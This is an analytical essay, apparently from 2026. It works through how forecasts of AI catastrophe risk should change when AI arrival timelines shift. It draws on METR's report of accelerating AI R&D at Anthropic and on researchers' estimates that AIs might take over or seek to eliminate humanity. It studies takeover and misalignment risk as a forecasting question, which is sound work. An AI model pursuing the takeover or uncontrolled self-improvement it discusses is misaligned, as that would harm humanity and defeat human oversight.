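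The closed form for a constant arrival hazard, R = c₀h/(h + λ), gives similar results. In the earlier example, doubling the hazard raised the total from 29.2% to 36.8%. A year without AI arriving lowers the original 29.2% to 27.7%, because the expected wait is unchanged but a year of safety work has cut the starting risk from 50% to 47.6%. If safety work had stopped for that year, the total would still be 29.2%.

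A forecaster shouldn't expect news about timelines to raise or lower the total on average, because anyone who can already tell that the next piece of news will bring the dates forward should bring them forward now. Under Lifland's risks and the 2026 weights, there is a 35% chance that AI arrives before 2030, in which case the risk is 60%, and a 65% chance that it doesn't, in which case the total becomes about 51.2%. The weighted average is 54.3%, which is today's total.

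Kokotajlo's forecasts, like Lifland's, have moved both later and earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2029 between January and August 2025. In the project's first-quarter update for 2026, his median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. If nothing else changed his view of the risk, his total should have fallen during 2025 and risen again in 2026.

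A forecast can change because the forecasters redefined the question. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that its forecasters had never settled whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and that some had assumed the dates excluded them. They now forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. If a date moves earlier because of this decision, the shift provides no new information about AI and should not change R.

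### When the risk schedule moves too

Evidence about dates is often evidence about danger as well. If AI is speeding up AI research, for example, takeoff may also be faster. The same news may also alarm people, and alarm can bring money, laws and international agreements. When both the distribution and the schedule change, the total changes by

ΔR = Σ (f′(t) − f(t))c(t) + Σ f′(t)(c′(t) − c(t))

where the primes mark the new values. The first sum is the effect of the new dates at the old risks. The second is the effect of the new risks, weighted by the new dates.

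Lower risk at each date can offset the change in dates. To bring Lifland's total back from 54.3% to 50.45%, the risk at every date would have to fall by 7% of its value, so the 60% for arrival before 2030 would become about 56%. With the median risks, it would have to fall by 17%, from 74.5% to about 62%. With the Metaculus schedule, it would have to fall by 30%. The steeper the schedule, the more preparation it takes to offset the same change in dates.

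An equal cut at every date is an optimistic assumption, because a law passed in 2027 can do little about AI that arrives that year. If the alarm reduces risk only for arrivals in 2030 or later, the necessary cut is 11% with Lifland's risks and 31% with the medians.

Alexander's figures suggest how easily risk might change by that much. On Astral Codex Ten, he estimates a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity if companies pursue safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encourage, and a 20% chance at the current level of effort. He also thinks the chance of doom differs by 20 percentage points between a really good alignment team, with years to work and plenty of computing power, and a mediocre team rushed by its company.

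On a 20% risk, cuts of 7% and 17% are 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points, a small part of the gap between Alexander's two teams. So it is quite possible that a stronger response would offset the whole change in dates since 2022, and just as possible that a closer race would push companies toward the rushed team and add several points. We can't tell from the size of the break-even which is more likely.

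Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes independent auditing as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. In the meantime, outside evaluators see what the companies choose to show them. Anthropic has promised six evaluators access like that of employees. This is more preparation than existed a year ago, but it is hard to argue that it has already reduced the risk of catastrophe if AI arrives in 2028 by a sixth.

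### Counting preparation twice

A forecaster's risk estimate for AI arriving in 2030 already includes the effect of the safety work they expect by then. Suppose the risk is 50% if AI arrives today and falls at 5% a year, so that it is 40.9% for arrival four years from now. After a year in which research goes as expected, that arrival date is three years away and its risk is still 40.9%. A forecaster who takes off another 5% for the year's research, to get 38.9%, counts that research twice. Doing this for every date would give a total risk of 26.4% after that year instead of 27.7%.

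The opposite mistake is to move the dates earlier and then raise the risk for each date because there will be less time to prepare. The difference between the risks for 2028 and 2035 is already an estimate of how much the lost time adds to the risk. The risk for a given date should change only if preparation is better or worse than the forecaster had expected for an arrival at that date.

This also limits how much the recent alarm should lower estimates of the risk. Someone who estimated in 2022 how dangerous AI would be in 2029 had to imagine the preceding years, when AI would presumably improve very quickly and frighten many people. If they imagined this, their 2029 estimate already accounts for a good deal of alarm, and only a stronger reaction than they expected should lower it.

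Alexander had settled on a 20% chance of doom before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. He now gives a pause a 40% chance, but he rejects cutting his estimate by 40%, to 12%. This is partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, with longer timelines and more warning shots, and partly because he expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger.

A made-up example shows how much the first reason matters. Half of all worlds are hopeful, with a 5% risk and a 70% chance of a pause, and the other half are grim, with a 35% risk and a 10% chance of a pause. The average risk is 20% and the average chance of a pause is 40%, as in Alexander's forecast. Even if a pause removed all the risk, the total would fall only to 16.5%, because most pauses would happen where there was little risk to remove. If a pause removed a fifth of the risk, the total would be 19.3%.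 Alexander guesses that the effect is a few percentage points and rounds the answer back to 20%.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5, led many people to change their dates. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes the findings at length.

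METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning those that a computer program or a language model can grade. Its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

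Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument. Ord suggests another reading of that part, which Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replies that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR also repeated the analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and almost every version gave a figure near two.

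Other companies' data are less dramatic. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published research later in November that found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's records of real work to track the length of task that its AI completes 80% of the time. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark results would have predicted.

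OpenAI's slower pace is a weaker objection than it may seem, because the arrival date depends on whichever company gets there first. Naam's objection is more serious, because taking over from humanity would require AI to handle messy situations that nobody can grade automatically. METR itself warns that progress on such work may not have sped up as much, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The evidence supports moving f(t) earlier, but by less than if everything AI does were improving twice as fast.

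### Why a doubled pace need not double the risk

If the remaining distance to dangerous AI is fixed, and the pace doubles and stays doubled, every waiting time is cut in half. In the closed form this is the same as doubling the arrival hazard, which raises the total by only about a quarter. The ratio of the new total to the old one is

2(h + λ) / (2h + λ)

which always lies between 1 and 2. It approaches 2 only if AI would otherwise have arrived long after researchers had made it safe. If AI was going to arrive well before then anyway, the ratio is close to 1 and extra speed makes little difference.

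METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace gives totals from 32.3% to 40.4%, and Ord's 1.4 gives 33.1%. The choice of speed-up can therefore change the total risk by several percentage points. If the speed-up keeps growing, the total moves closer to the initial risk of 50% but can't exceed it unless the schedule changes.

With the same risk curve, halving all the waiting times in Ord's own arrival forecast from earlier in the year raises the total from about 23% to 29–30%. It seems more reasonable for the news to halve only the 10% and median waits and leave the 90% date a century away, which gives a total of 26–28%. The effect can be much larger for someone who was sure that AI was far off. For a forecaster certain that AI would arrive in exactly 40 years, halving the wait would raise the risk from 6.8% to 18.4%.

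A faster pace on benchmarks may also shorten the wait by less than half. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's employees told METR the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Yet the company's overall progress had only about doubled. Either the employees overestimate the benefit or something other than their own work limits the pace. If something else is the limit, further productivity gains might also have a limited effect.

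METR's finding is much weaker evidence about c(t). It concerns how quickly models gain abilities, and a model that reaches a dangerous level sooner isn't necessarily more likely to be misaligned when it gets there. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in response that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His claim is about when the danger comes, which the new arrival dates already account for.

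The finding could still affect the schedule through the pace of safety research. With a doubled hazard, the total in the closed form would stay at 29.2% if safety research also became twice as fast, but would be 32.6% if it became only 50% faster. Alexander gives reasons to expect a smaller gain for alignment, which is partly philosophical and lacks the clear right answers that companies use to train their models. But he thinks skill at machine learning research should carry over to some extent, and that some alignment work, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), has fairly objective measures of success.

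Faster takeoff could instead raise the risk at every date. Rodriguez points out that each round of self-improvement leaves less time to check a new model before it helps to build the next. If the risk at every date rose by a fifth, the total with a doubled hazard would be 44.2% instead of 36.8%. The risk at every date would have to fall by about 21% to cancel the doubled hazard.

### What researchers said about their own estimates

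Public reactions to the METR report mostly gave new dates. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% this year, called the report a big update toward superintelligence within one to two years. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. Neither statement includes a new figure for total risk.

Shlegeris came closest to supplying both inputs. He puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and he thinks AIs will probably take over if that happens. If "probably" means more than 50%, that one year contributes at least about 17 percentage points to his total.

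The news didn't necessarily add 17 points. Suppose, using invented figures, that he had previously given the year a 10% chance, and thinks the risk is 60% if AI arrives within the year and 40% if it arrives later. The year's contribution then rises from 6 points to 20, but the total rises by only about 0.233 × 20, or 4.7 points, because the probability that moved into the year already carried a 40% risk at later dates.

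Mowshowitz thinks many of the revisions were overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress in similar terms for months, and he suspects that people who changed their minds in November had not listened earlier. He also worries that some have now gone too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Both errors are in f(t). He is pessimistic about the risk if superintelligence does arrive in 2027, because he has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well.

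Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a risk estimate that depends on how fast people build AI instead of when it arrives. The introduction to his lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), gives his estimate that an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects the risk to remain very high even with realistic policy responses. A forecaster could use his 50% as the risk for a rushed arrival in 2027 or 2028, but should not then raise it to account for the rush, because the estimate already assumes one.
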